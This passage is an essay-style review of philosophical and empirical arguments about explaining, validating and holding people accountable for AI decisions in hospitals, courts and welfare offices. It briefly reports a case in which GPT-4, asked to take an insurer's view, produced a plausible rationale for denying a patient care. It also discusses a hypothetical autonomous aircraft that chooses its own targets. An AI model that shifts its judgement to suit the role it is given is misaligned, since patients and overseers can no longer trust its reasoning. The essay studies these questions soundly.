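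One way around this, which he does not discuss at this point, is for a judge or doctor to decide the case afresh, without looking at the network's output. They do not need the network's reasoning to do so, and the appeal produces its own reasons. A fresh decision costs as much as the human decision that the network replaced, so it is affordable only if few people appeal.

People who want to change the next decision need different information. Vredenburgh argues that to plan ahead, they need causal knowledge about the world, such as what generally helps borrowers repay a loan, and the rule the institution applies. They don't need the causal history of one output. Even the information they do need is of little use for many medical decisions. The woman would have scored 0.6 with a lower lactate, for example, but she can't lower it by trying.

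An explanation also achieves little by itself. Vredenburgh points out that people can't overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless to people who can't tell whether they should appeal. When Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility decisions, applicants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Under the old system they could have called a caseworker to find out which signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. A person who could look at the file would have helped them more than a description of the software.

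### Grounds for the person who decides

Defenders of automation tend to assume that more accurate systems lead to better decisions. Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, and still concludes that decision-makers need explanations:

1. In high-stakes settings, a person usually stands between the system's output and the final decision.
2. The outcome therefore depends on whether that person follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.
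3. A bare output and an accuracy figure give them little help in telling these cases apart.
4. So people reject good advice or accept bad advice, and an accurate system may not improve decisions at all.
5. Explanations would make outputs easier to check, and would help others to correct the mistakes that still get through.

For the fourth step he cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They answered first, saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answers. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without the system and only 53.9% with it, because those who disagreed with the system kept their own answer 72% of the time. The experiment shows that an accurate system need not make its users more accurate, though judging hotel reviews is very different from making decisions in intensive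 care.

The fifth step is the weakest. Buijsman admits that studies of common explanation methods, which show people the most important inputs or how a different input would have changed the output, found little or no improvement in decisions. He replies that these methods gave participants no understanding, since participants also became no better at predicting what the system would do. This is a reasonable reading, but it leaves his claim dependent on a handful of more favourable experiments. In two, explanations designed for the task made the system easier to check and reduced overreliance. In another, by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

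Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. He concludes that institutions must be able to explain the decision, which they can do without explaining the system. He describes a sepsis tool that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down. The doctor can then explain the final diagnosis from the test results alone. He also describes a health insurer whose system pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without any AI advice. Everyone whose claim is refused can get reasons from the person who refused it. This approach allows black boxes, but it discourages institutions from using systems like the bed network, whose output is nearly the decision itself.

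Doctors also need to know what an output means, which is a smaller demand than knowing what caused it. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, give the example of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function that ranges from fairly harmless to fatal. A review of algorithms that predict it found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the algorithms claimed to follow a widely accepted standard, but many ignored urine output, the part of that standard that best predicts how patients will do. A doctor who sees a warning of kidney injury can't know how to respond without knowing which definition the algorithm uses. Clear documentation would solve this problem, even if no one could explain how the algorithm reached its output.

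Pierce and colleagues conclude that doctors need justification for treating the current patient, and that accuracy is enough to provide it. In their view, causal explanations matter mainly because they improve the care of future patients. Buijsman argues that knowing the internal causes of outputs would also be valuable if it helped doctors notice which outputs are wrong.

### Respect for people under an institution's power

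An institution could make the right decision and still wrong somebody by refusing to tell them how it decides. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate teachers. Vredenburgh quotes Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher there, some of whose colleagues lost their jobs because of the model's outputs and could find nobody to explain why. Bax asked how the city could justify "evaluating people by a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

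Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation. On this account, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and must do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision-makers to account for their mistakes. It matters most in institutions that have power over people and that they can't realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.

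This argument supports a right to a high-level description of the rules, the main reasons for them, and free help from experts who can interpret them. It does not support a right to see the inner workings of a model. An institution may keep using a complex model and explain it with simpler rules that approximate its behaviour. This limits the burden of the requirement, but an inaccurate summary may give people only the illusion of understanding.

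Vredenburgh argues that when a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give them no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. When the decision hands out benefits, on this view, a more abstract explanation can be enough. Jailing a defendant clearly belongs to the first kind. The intensive-care bed is harder to classify, because the woman may well be entitled to care, but understanding the rules would not enable her to change her behaviour to qualify.

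A related argument starts from public reason, the idea that those who exercise political power must justify it with reasons that citizens of different religions and values could all accept. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. Buijsman reports that for Lazar even the best possible outcomes would not make power exercised through such systems legitimate.

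One reply is that public reason concerns why a state permits a system to decide a class of cases, and a regulator can justify that permission without knowing how the system works inside. This is convincing for a diagnostic network that a public agency has tested and approved, but less so for a court, where the state owes a defendant reasons for what it does to him in particular.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right in most cases. They argue that an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what defenders of the right want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in other areas of social and scientific policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered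 to support a right. It is hard to find out how rare these cases are, because an unjustified decision may never come to light if nobody explains it. Their objection is stronger against a right to know what inside the model caused a decision than against Vredenburgh's main demand, that institutions state their rules and give reasons for them.

### Exposing discrimination

Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. The applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Vredenburgh, who tells the story, doubts that an applicant without such a father would have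 complained. A layperson can't learn from a score alone what the test is supposed to measure or why an employer thinks it relevant, so they can't see that anything is wrong with the test.

Buijsman summarises an argument by the philosopher Maya Krishnan that the distribution of a system's outcomes is enough to reveal bias, and that developers can correct it without making the system explainable. US regulators already work partly in this way, treating it as a warning sign if an employer hires one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest hiring rate. If a firm hires 50 of 100 applicants without a disability and 30 of 100 with one, the ratio is 60%, which anyone with the hiring records can calculate.

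A ratio of 60% doesn't establish that the firm has discriminated, since the difference might have a legitimate reason. Vredenburgh describes how US law therefore requires employers to justify a practice once statistics show a troubling pattern. The causes inside the model may never be examined. But somebody has to collect the statistics, and Behm could not have done that from his own rejections.

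Sometimes a list of a model's inputs is enough to reveal discrimination. The Dutch risk model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. A list of inputs is not enough for scans, because a network can detect a patient's group from the image itself. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team, which found that networks trained to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans exploited cues to sex and race that people can't see. The researchers looked for overlap between maps of the image regions that mattered for predicting the disease and maps of those that mattered for predicting sex or race. Deleting the patient's race from the record would not have removed the cue from the scan. Overlap suggests a shortcut but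 doesn't prove one, since a disease and a demographic trait may affect the same tissue. Still, without some view of what inside the model drove its predictions, the researchers would not have known where to look.

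## The case for relying on tested accuracy instead

The hospital could answer the woman with pneumonia without explaining its network. It could tell her that fewer patients died in a large trial when the network allocated the beds, and that staff check the results every month. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two views on whether such an answer is enough when a system advises a doctor. On the Explanation View, a doctor is justified in using a black box's output only if she is offered a post hoc explanation of why the system produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified in using it if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests required of drugs and medical devices.

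On the Explanation View an explanation is necessary, and on the Validation View testing is sufficient, so the two views conflict over a well-tested system that nobody can explain. Both could be wrong, because testing may not be enough and what is missing may be something other than an explanation of the output.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for relying on validation in 2019. He starts by noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) lists further examples from other writers, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

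London then argues that medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements got lung cancer and died more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

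Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. When a patient is older than the people in the trials or has other illnesses, the doctor adjusts the treatment from experience. She may be unable to explain the basis for the adjustment, and an equally qualified colleague might make a different one. London concludes that where medicine knows little about causes, careful testing protects patients better than a plausible explanation does. Choosing a less accurate system because it is simpler means more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that make up for these harms.

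London wants regulators to approve a system only for the specific task on which developers have validated it, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. In his view, developers should test it on varied data and then compare it with current care in prospective trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards. He thinks the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data shows the danger of using a model for a decision nobody validated it for. This is fair, but somebody has to notice the mismatch, and the researchers on the original project did so by reading a rule.

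The history also shows that a plausible theory can't replace a trial, which is a narrower conclusion than London's critics sometimes attribute to him. An explanation can still add to a trial, since researchers use theories to decide which treatments to test and which side effects to look for.

### Trust in the process behind an output

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) make a related argument from the theory of knowledge. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They think hospital staff can be justified in believing that a dose is right because the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view called computational reliabilism. If dose-AI has been right so far because it is reliable, its next dose is more likely to be right than if it had merely been lucky.

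Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish reliability from luck:

- Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check whether a result depends on some quirk of the model.
- The system, and the methods used to build it, have a record of success or failure.
- Experts in the field judge the system and its results.

None of this requires anyone to follow the calculation. But the theory does not specify how much reliability is enough, which matters a great deal for decisions about chemotherapy.

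Durán and Jongsma also doubt that post hoc explanations can give doctors a reason to trust an opaque algorithm. The algorithm that produces the explanation may be just as opaque, so the doctor would still need a reason to believe that the explanation is correct. This objection doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second algorithm to explain them. Durán and Jongsma also accept that some insight into a system's workings would add to the evidence that it is reliable, so they are less opposed to transparency than their paper's title suggests.

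Durán and Jongsma accept advice from black-box algorithms but oppose letting them make decisions, because even a reliable output does not settle what to do. They want people to deliberate about each recommendation. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups accept the algorithm's estimate, and both are putting safety first.

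### The charge of a double standard

Doctors and judges may be unable to explain their own decisions accurately, though people who demand explanations from a network tend to assume they can. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hatherley and colleagues quote their observation that people are often mistaken about their real motives and can "invent post hoc rationalisations". A judge who refuses bail because he is tired and irritable may sincerely believe that he did so because the charge was serious. His stated reason would then be an unfaithful post hoc explanation of a black box.

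In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises to reject it. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems are not transparent enough.

The premise about equal transparency is plausible for what caused a decision, but less plausible for what justifies it. Causes are in one respect easier to study in a network, because researchers can rerun a case with one fact changed, as they can when testing for racial bias. But a judge's reasons can be checked against the evidence and the law even if they weren't what moved him, and an appeal court can overturn a decision if its reasons are bad. Lawyers can question the judge, and the prospect of criticism or sanctions gives him a motive to take care. A network has no such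 motive, although its developer and the court that bought it might.

The other premise is also doubtful. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. One possible reason for a higher standard is that a network can repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it. Also, if judges often rationalise, we could demand more from judges instead of less from machines.

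So the charge works against someone who rejects a network only because nobody can trace what caused its output, but not against someone who wants reasons that other people can check.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis already make decisions that lives depend on, without a person reviewing each one first. People usually judge these taxis by how often they crash over a given distance. A car may keep driving without anyone having to explain why it braked or changed lanes.

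Most of the evidence concerns Waymo's self-driving cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) seems to be the latest comparison with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal, and covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo funded the study, and its own researchers did it. They divided crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An earlier study over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

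*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Newer figures, covering more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, show 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, according to Quartz (2026).

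A study from outside Waymo found a smaller but still large advantage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint, submitted to a journal, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in almost 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.1 for people, a reduction of 68%.

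To get these numbers, the researchers had to judge which crashes to count. Companies report scrapes that a human driver would never mention, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the researchers therefore estimated which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and kept only 22% of the 736 they considered from all companies. A stricter or looser rule would have changed Waymo's rate.

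The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance.

The comparison covered limited areas of four cities and left out freeways, which Waymo's cars didn't use at the time. It also validates only one company's cars. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

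Fatal crashes are so rare that even this much driving gives limited evidence about them. If a fleet has a fatal crash rate of $r$ per mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5% when $rn = 3$. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one before we could be 95% confident that it was safer. A medical network that rarely makes a fatal mistake is hard to test for the same reason, and few trials are large enough to do it.

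Driving otherwise suits this method unusually well, because a crash is immediate and visible, and everybody agrees that it is bad. In medicine, it may take years to learn whether a treatment was right, and in justice, no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### When conditions change

A system's accuracy in testing may not hold under other conditions. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, from photographs of the eye. Google had trained it on well-lit, perfectly centred images, and it was right about 90% of the time, roughly as often as a person. In real clinics, many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre. The system did much worse on some of these and could not read others, which made more work for the nurses.

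A system can also mislead people when its accuracy has not changed. Suppose a network flags 90% of patients with a disease and clears 90% of those without it. At the hospital that tested it, 20% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 180 who are ill and 80 who are healthy, so about 69% of flagged patients are ill. A local clinic then starts to use it, but only 2% of the clinic's patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients there, it flags 18 who are ill and 98 who are healthy, so only about 16% of flagged patients are ill. The network's accuracy is 90% in both places, but a doctor at the clinic who treats every flagged patient will mostly be treating healthy people.

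Defenders of validation can reply that hospitals should test a system locally before using it and keep checking it afterward, as London recommends. This is a good rule, but learning how patients fared takes time, and a faulty system can harm people in the meantime. Even for driverless cars, IIHS president David Harkey thinks the current data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

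An explanation can sometimes give an earlier warning. Someone who knew that the COVID-19 networks relied on X-ray markers could predict their failure at a hospital with different markers before they misdiagnosed anyone there.

Theunissen and Browning argue that doctors mainly need a different kind of explanation, which they call institutional. Developers would tell doctors what the system is for, which patients' data they used, how they measured accuracy, and who checks for failures. For example, a doctor who knows that a skin-cancer network learned mostly from images of light skin can be more cautious about its output for a patient with dark skin, without knowing how it classified any particular mole. This explanation would not meet the Explanation View's requirement, but it would give doctors more information than an accuracy figure alone.

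### Reasons for one patient

A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain how it works, but she can explain to the patient why she is prescribing it: what the diagnosis is, how people with that diagnosis did in trials, what the side effects are, and why she prefers it to the alternatives. A network that refuses someone a bed makes the decision itself, which a drug never does. London's comparison with drugs is therefore a stronger argument for opaque tools used by a doctor who has her own reasons than for autonomous decisions.

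Defenders can answer that trials can also test a way of making decisions. A hospital could randomly assign some wards to use the network and others to rely on doctors, then count the deaths in each group. If the wards using the network had fewer deaths, the hospital would have a good reason to use it in general. The woman still wouldn't learn from the trial why she in particular was refused a bed.

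Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that a doctor and patient are supposed to make together. He takes an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which a black box ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor knows the system is very accurate but can't tell her why it ranked this operation above the alternatives. Holm thinks the patient therefore can't make a properly informed choice.

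Part of the difficulty is that the system gives her little to compare. If it also estimated her chances of survival and of side effects under each treatment, she could weigh them by her own values even if nobody could explain the estimates. Durán and Jongsma similarly propose that the system rank several suitable treatments and that the doctor be able to explain what each would mean for the patient. Holm's objection still has some force when the estimates differ from what her doctor expects, because knowing that the system is usually right gives them no way to work out whether the system or the doctor has missed something.

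### Whether preferring accuracy could harm patients

Hatherley and colleagues argue that preferring accurate black boxes over less accurate interpretable systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for the opposite preference. Like Buijsman, they stress that the benefit of accuracy depends on how people respond to a system's advice. Experts in particular often reject an algorithm's advice, even after seeing it perform well, and they are more likely to do so if it seems opaque. Some users also care less about accuracy than London assumes. In one study of pathologists, who examine tissue for disease, some only wanted the system to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves.

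A little arithmetic shows how the more accurate system could lose. Let $d$ be the doctors' accuracy on their own, $a$ the system's accuracy, and $f$ the share of cases in which doctors follow the system. If that share is the same whether the system is right or wrong, and the doctors are equally accurate in the cases where they ignore it, their accuracy with the system is

$$d + f(a - d).$$

Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases. A black-box model is right in 90%, but doctors follow it only 30% of the time, so their accuracy rises to 83%. An interpretable model is right in 85%, and doctors follow it 80% of the time, so their accuracy rises to 84%.

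Hatherley and colleagues' argument refutes the view that systems should be chosen by accuracy alone. It is weaker against London's full position, because he asks for trials that measure patient outcomes, and if doctors ignored a black box in such a trial, that would count against the system. The argument also depends on doctors making better use of interpretable systems. That may be so, but doctors could also follow an interpretable model when it is wrong, and only a trial would show which effect was larger. Where a network acts without a doctor, nobody can ignore its output, so this reason for preferring an interpretable model does not apply.

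## The case for keeping the decision with an accountable person

Suppose the bed network has passed every test so far. Fewer patients died on the trial wards that used it, and it gives a faithful explanation of every score. The hospital therefore lets it refuse beds without human approval. It refuses the woman with pneumonia, she dies on an ordinary ward, and an inquiry concludes that intensive care would have saved her. Her family can find out how the network calculated her score of 0.4 and how often it is right, but they may find that no person decided to refuse her the bed.

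Some people think that, however good a network is, a decision about someone's life or liberty needs a person who has considered the case, has to answer questions about it, and could lose their reputation or licence if they were careless.

The case for keeping the decision with an accountable person depends on accountability having some value apart from its effect on accuracy. Accountable people may take more care, but in the example where professionals made 2,000 more mistakes a year than the machine, their error rate already reflected any extra care they took because they feared the consequences.

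### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it seems unfair to blame anyone, because nobody controlled or could foresee what the machine did. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the premise that we can hold someone responsible only if she knows the relevant facts about what she is doing and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can use the operating manual to work out who meets these conditions. It specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that behaviour, and the manufacturer is responsible for anything else. If a man burns down his house with a normal candle, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

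Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. Programmers don't write a neural network's rules, and some systems keep learning while in use. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias thinks a statistical guarantee doesn't settle who is responsible when the machine fails. If he is right, the hospital can't answer the woman's family by citing its trial.

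Matthias's medical example is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. A pathologist could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias argues that the system is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and that nobody would need it if every machine came with one. His argument doesn't cover hospitals that have pathologists and want the system because it is faster or more accurate, though checking every case would reduce the gain there too.

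The gap looks smaller for the bed network than for the lifts. The hospital can freeze the weights so that the network doesn't change after testing. Nobody can foresee which patients it will get wrong, but blame doesn't usually require that. We blame a surgeon who operates without blood ready, even though surgeons can't foresee which patient will bleed heavily. Similarly, a hospital that knows its network wrongly refuses some patients is to blame if it could easily have prevented those refusals. If it took every reasonable precaution, the woman's death was an accident of the kind medicine has always had. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and that society spreads their cost through taxes and insurance.

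Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that in war this is not good enough. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. He considers whom we could put on trial:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Blaming them for what it chose after learning from experience would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
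- The commanding officer knowingly took a risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. But if the aircraft really chose its own target, punishing the officer means punishing her for a choice she did not control.
- The machine is a suitable target for punishment only if it can suffer, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be responsible for them. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing him, and that his relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. Accidents happen in any war, but it is wrong to use a weapon if typically nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.

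This argument applies only partly to hospitals, for two reasons. War involves killing people on purpose, whereas the bed network is meant to save as many as possible. Sparrow is also writing about machines with something like beliefs and desires of their own, and he thinks weapons that merely guide themselves to a target raise no new ethical questions. A network that turns a patient's record into a number has more in common with those self-guiding weapons. A system that planned and carried out a patient's treatment over several weeks would be closer to the aircraft in his example. Sparrow later concedes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the theoretical case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though he still thinks it supports a ban.

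### Deciding beforehand who will answer

Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Schieman, discussing the same argument, grants that people who let lethal robots loose are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do. If so, the practical problem is to decide which people are responsible, and for what.

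The hospital could appoint a medical director who answers for everything the network does. Sparrow objects that this would be unfair to her, since she doesn't control each decision. The objection is strong if answering means going to prison. It is much weaker if she took the job voluntarily, can change the cut-off or switch the network off, and has to explain failures, put them right and perhaps resign. Unlike guilt, a duty to answer for an act doesn't require control over it. But if she couldn't change the cut-off or switch the network off, she would only be a convenient person to blame.

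Responsibility can also be shared according to what each party actually controlled. The developer could answer for the training data, the hospital for the cut-off, and the regulator for approving the network. But each might blame the others when a patient's family asks who was at fault, so one of them must have a duty to answer first.

Alternatively, the hospital could accept responsibility as an institution and compensate the family without anyone having to prove fault. This is the strongest objection to requiring a human decision-maker, because it seems to offer both the machine's lower error rate and accountability. The family get an apology, money and an institution that must change its practice, and lack only a person who considered the woman's case.

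Whether it matters that a person considers each case seems to depend on the decision. Laboratory machines already measure blood samples without a person considering each one, and few patients feel wronged by this. If a machine gets a result wrong, they want the laboratory to correct it. Anyone who argues that a person should decide who gets a hospital bed has to explain how that decision differs from a blood test.

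### Reasons as part of judging

Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, who argues that giving reasons is part of judicial power. On this view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case, can defend it, and has left it open to review. De Oliveira would allow systems that support a judge's decision but not those that substitute for it. The test is whether a human author's reasoning still legally decides the case. The machine's accuracy does not affect the result of this test, just as a perfect forecast of an election would not entitle anyone to cancel the vote.

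De Oliveira says that statistical systems can't supply the justification because they output correlations, not reasons specific to the case. This is true of a risk score but less clearly true of a language model, which can write ten pages about the evidence in one case and respond to each side's arguments. An appeal court could review those pages as it reviews a judge's. The argument then has to rest on the requirement that a human write the justification.

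An example from medicine suggests why it might matter who writes the reasons for a decision. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports a case presented by Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics there. When someone asked the language model GPT-4 to take the perspective of a health insurer, it gave a scientifically grounded rationale for denying a patient care, and its judgement changed although the facts about the patient had not. A good lawyer can also argue either side, but a judge has to stand by the side she chose, and lawyers in the next similar case will quote her reasons back to her. A court could give a model fixed instructions so that it always played the same role, but then the people who wrote the instructions would have to answer for them.

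Juries are hard to reconcile with this theory because in England and the United States they normally convict people without giving reasons. Anyone who accepts their verdicts must think either that the judge's directions and the chance of an appeal supply enough reasoning, or that a defendant is entitled to be judged by other people, whether or not they explain their verdict.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, concludes in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. The right to such a tribunal comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the UN committee that interprets the covenant calls the right absolute. The covenant doesn't explicitly require judges to be human, so this is her interpretation, and it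 binds no state.

Judges whom Satterthwaite consulted agreed that AI must never replace a person in making final decisions, but for different reasons. Some thought family cases need human understanding. Others thought that only a human finding of guilt respects a defendant's dignity, or that AI cannot reason. The claim about dignity would hold even if systems improved enough to make the claim about reasoning false. Satterthwaite also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which held in 2025 that legitimacy comes from the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". That is partly a prediction about what people will accept, and it may be true for a murder trial but not for a parking fine.

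"Access to a human judge" could mean that a person decides every case, or that anyone who wants a human judge can have one. Satterthwaite argues that people should not have to give up human adjudication even for small claims, because they may depend heavily on the money. This rules out a compulsory machine court, but perhaps not one that both sides choose. That choice would hardly be free, though, if a machine took ten minutes to decide a case and a judge took ten years. People also have a right to a hearing without unreasonable delay, and a state with too few judges may be unable to provide both that and a human judge. Satterthwaite notes that Brazil had over 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and that many people there think faster decisions are worth some risk from AI.

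A judge's signature doesn't guarantee that the judge made the decision. Satterthwaite points out that a summary that plays down some of the evidence may lead a judge to disregard that evidence, and that a judge who repeats all of the machine's work to check it saves no time. She also reports UNESCO's warning that judges may start writing reasons for departing from the system's suggestion instead of reasons for their decision. A human would then still write the judgment, but the losing side would not get the reasoning that De Oliveira wants to preserve.

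### Where a line in medicine would fall

*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* proposes "ethical redlines" around clinical decisions that must stay under human authority, however capable AI becomes. It argues that tests measure only competence, which is just one reason people trust doctors. A student with perfect marks still needs years of supervised training. Patients also rely on licensing boards, peer review and malpractice suits, all of which need an identifiable person to act against. They may also tell a doctor things they would not tell someone with no stake in what happens next.

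Students eventually qualify, so the comparison with them supports a long period of supervision better than a permanent ban. One reply to the point about boards and lawsuits is that a hospital can be held accountable for its network. A permanent ban therefore needs a reason based on the decision itself.

Many people would not let a machine decide to withdraw life support. The risk to life can't be the only reason, because an implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock without anyone's approval, and a patient would be foolish to want it to wait for a cardiologist. Nor can the reason be that the decision is irreversible, since refusing a patient a hospital bed may be just as final.

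A better reason is that withdrawing life support requires judgments that no prediction can replace, such as whether this patient would have accepted life with a severe disability, and when a chance of recovery is too small. People usually have time to discuss these questions because life support keeps the patient alive. A redline against automating the decision does little harm here. The same redline around cancer diagnosis in Matthias's rural clinic would leave patients with no diagnosis at all.

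Allocating an intensive-care bed is a mixed case, because ranking patients involves values as well as prediction, and there is little time to discuss those values. Even if the hospital sets its priorities in a published rule, a doctor could keep the power to override it for a patient it doesn't fit.

A redline may also protect less than it appears to. If the network puts a patient's chance of recovery at 1% and the doctor withdraws treatment, the doctor has made the decision, but the estimate largely determined it. Sparrow raises the same problem about fighter pilots who fire because a computer has labelled an aircraft as hostile. The hospital might never discover that an estimate was wrong, because if doctors withdraw treatment from every patient with a score of 1%, nearly all of those patients will die and the estimate will look correct. Doctors could write down their own prognosis before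 they see the network's, which would at least show how often the two differ.

### What an explanation can add

Some objections to machine decisions would be much weaker if the decisions could be explained. In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, Byrnes and Robinson (2025) oppose automating the ethics consultations that hospitals offer their staff, partly because they worry that advice from a black box would leave staff unable to explain and justify treatment decisions to patients and colleagues. A faithful explanation that staff understood would partly address this concern. It would not address the objection of Sarah Hull, a cardiologist and clinical ethicist at Yale, who according to ReachMD argues that AI lacks the moral agency that ethical decisions require.

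Explanations can help a doctor decide for her own reasons. If she learns that age and lactate lowered the woman's score, she can check the lactate result and consider whether age should count. She can then refuse the bed for reasons she is prepared to defend to the family, or offer it despite the score.

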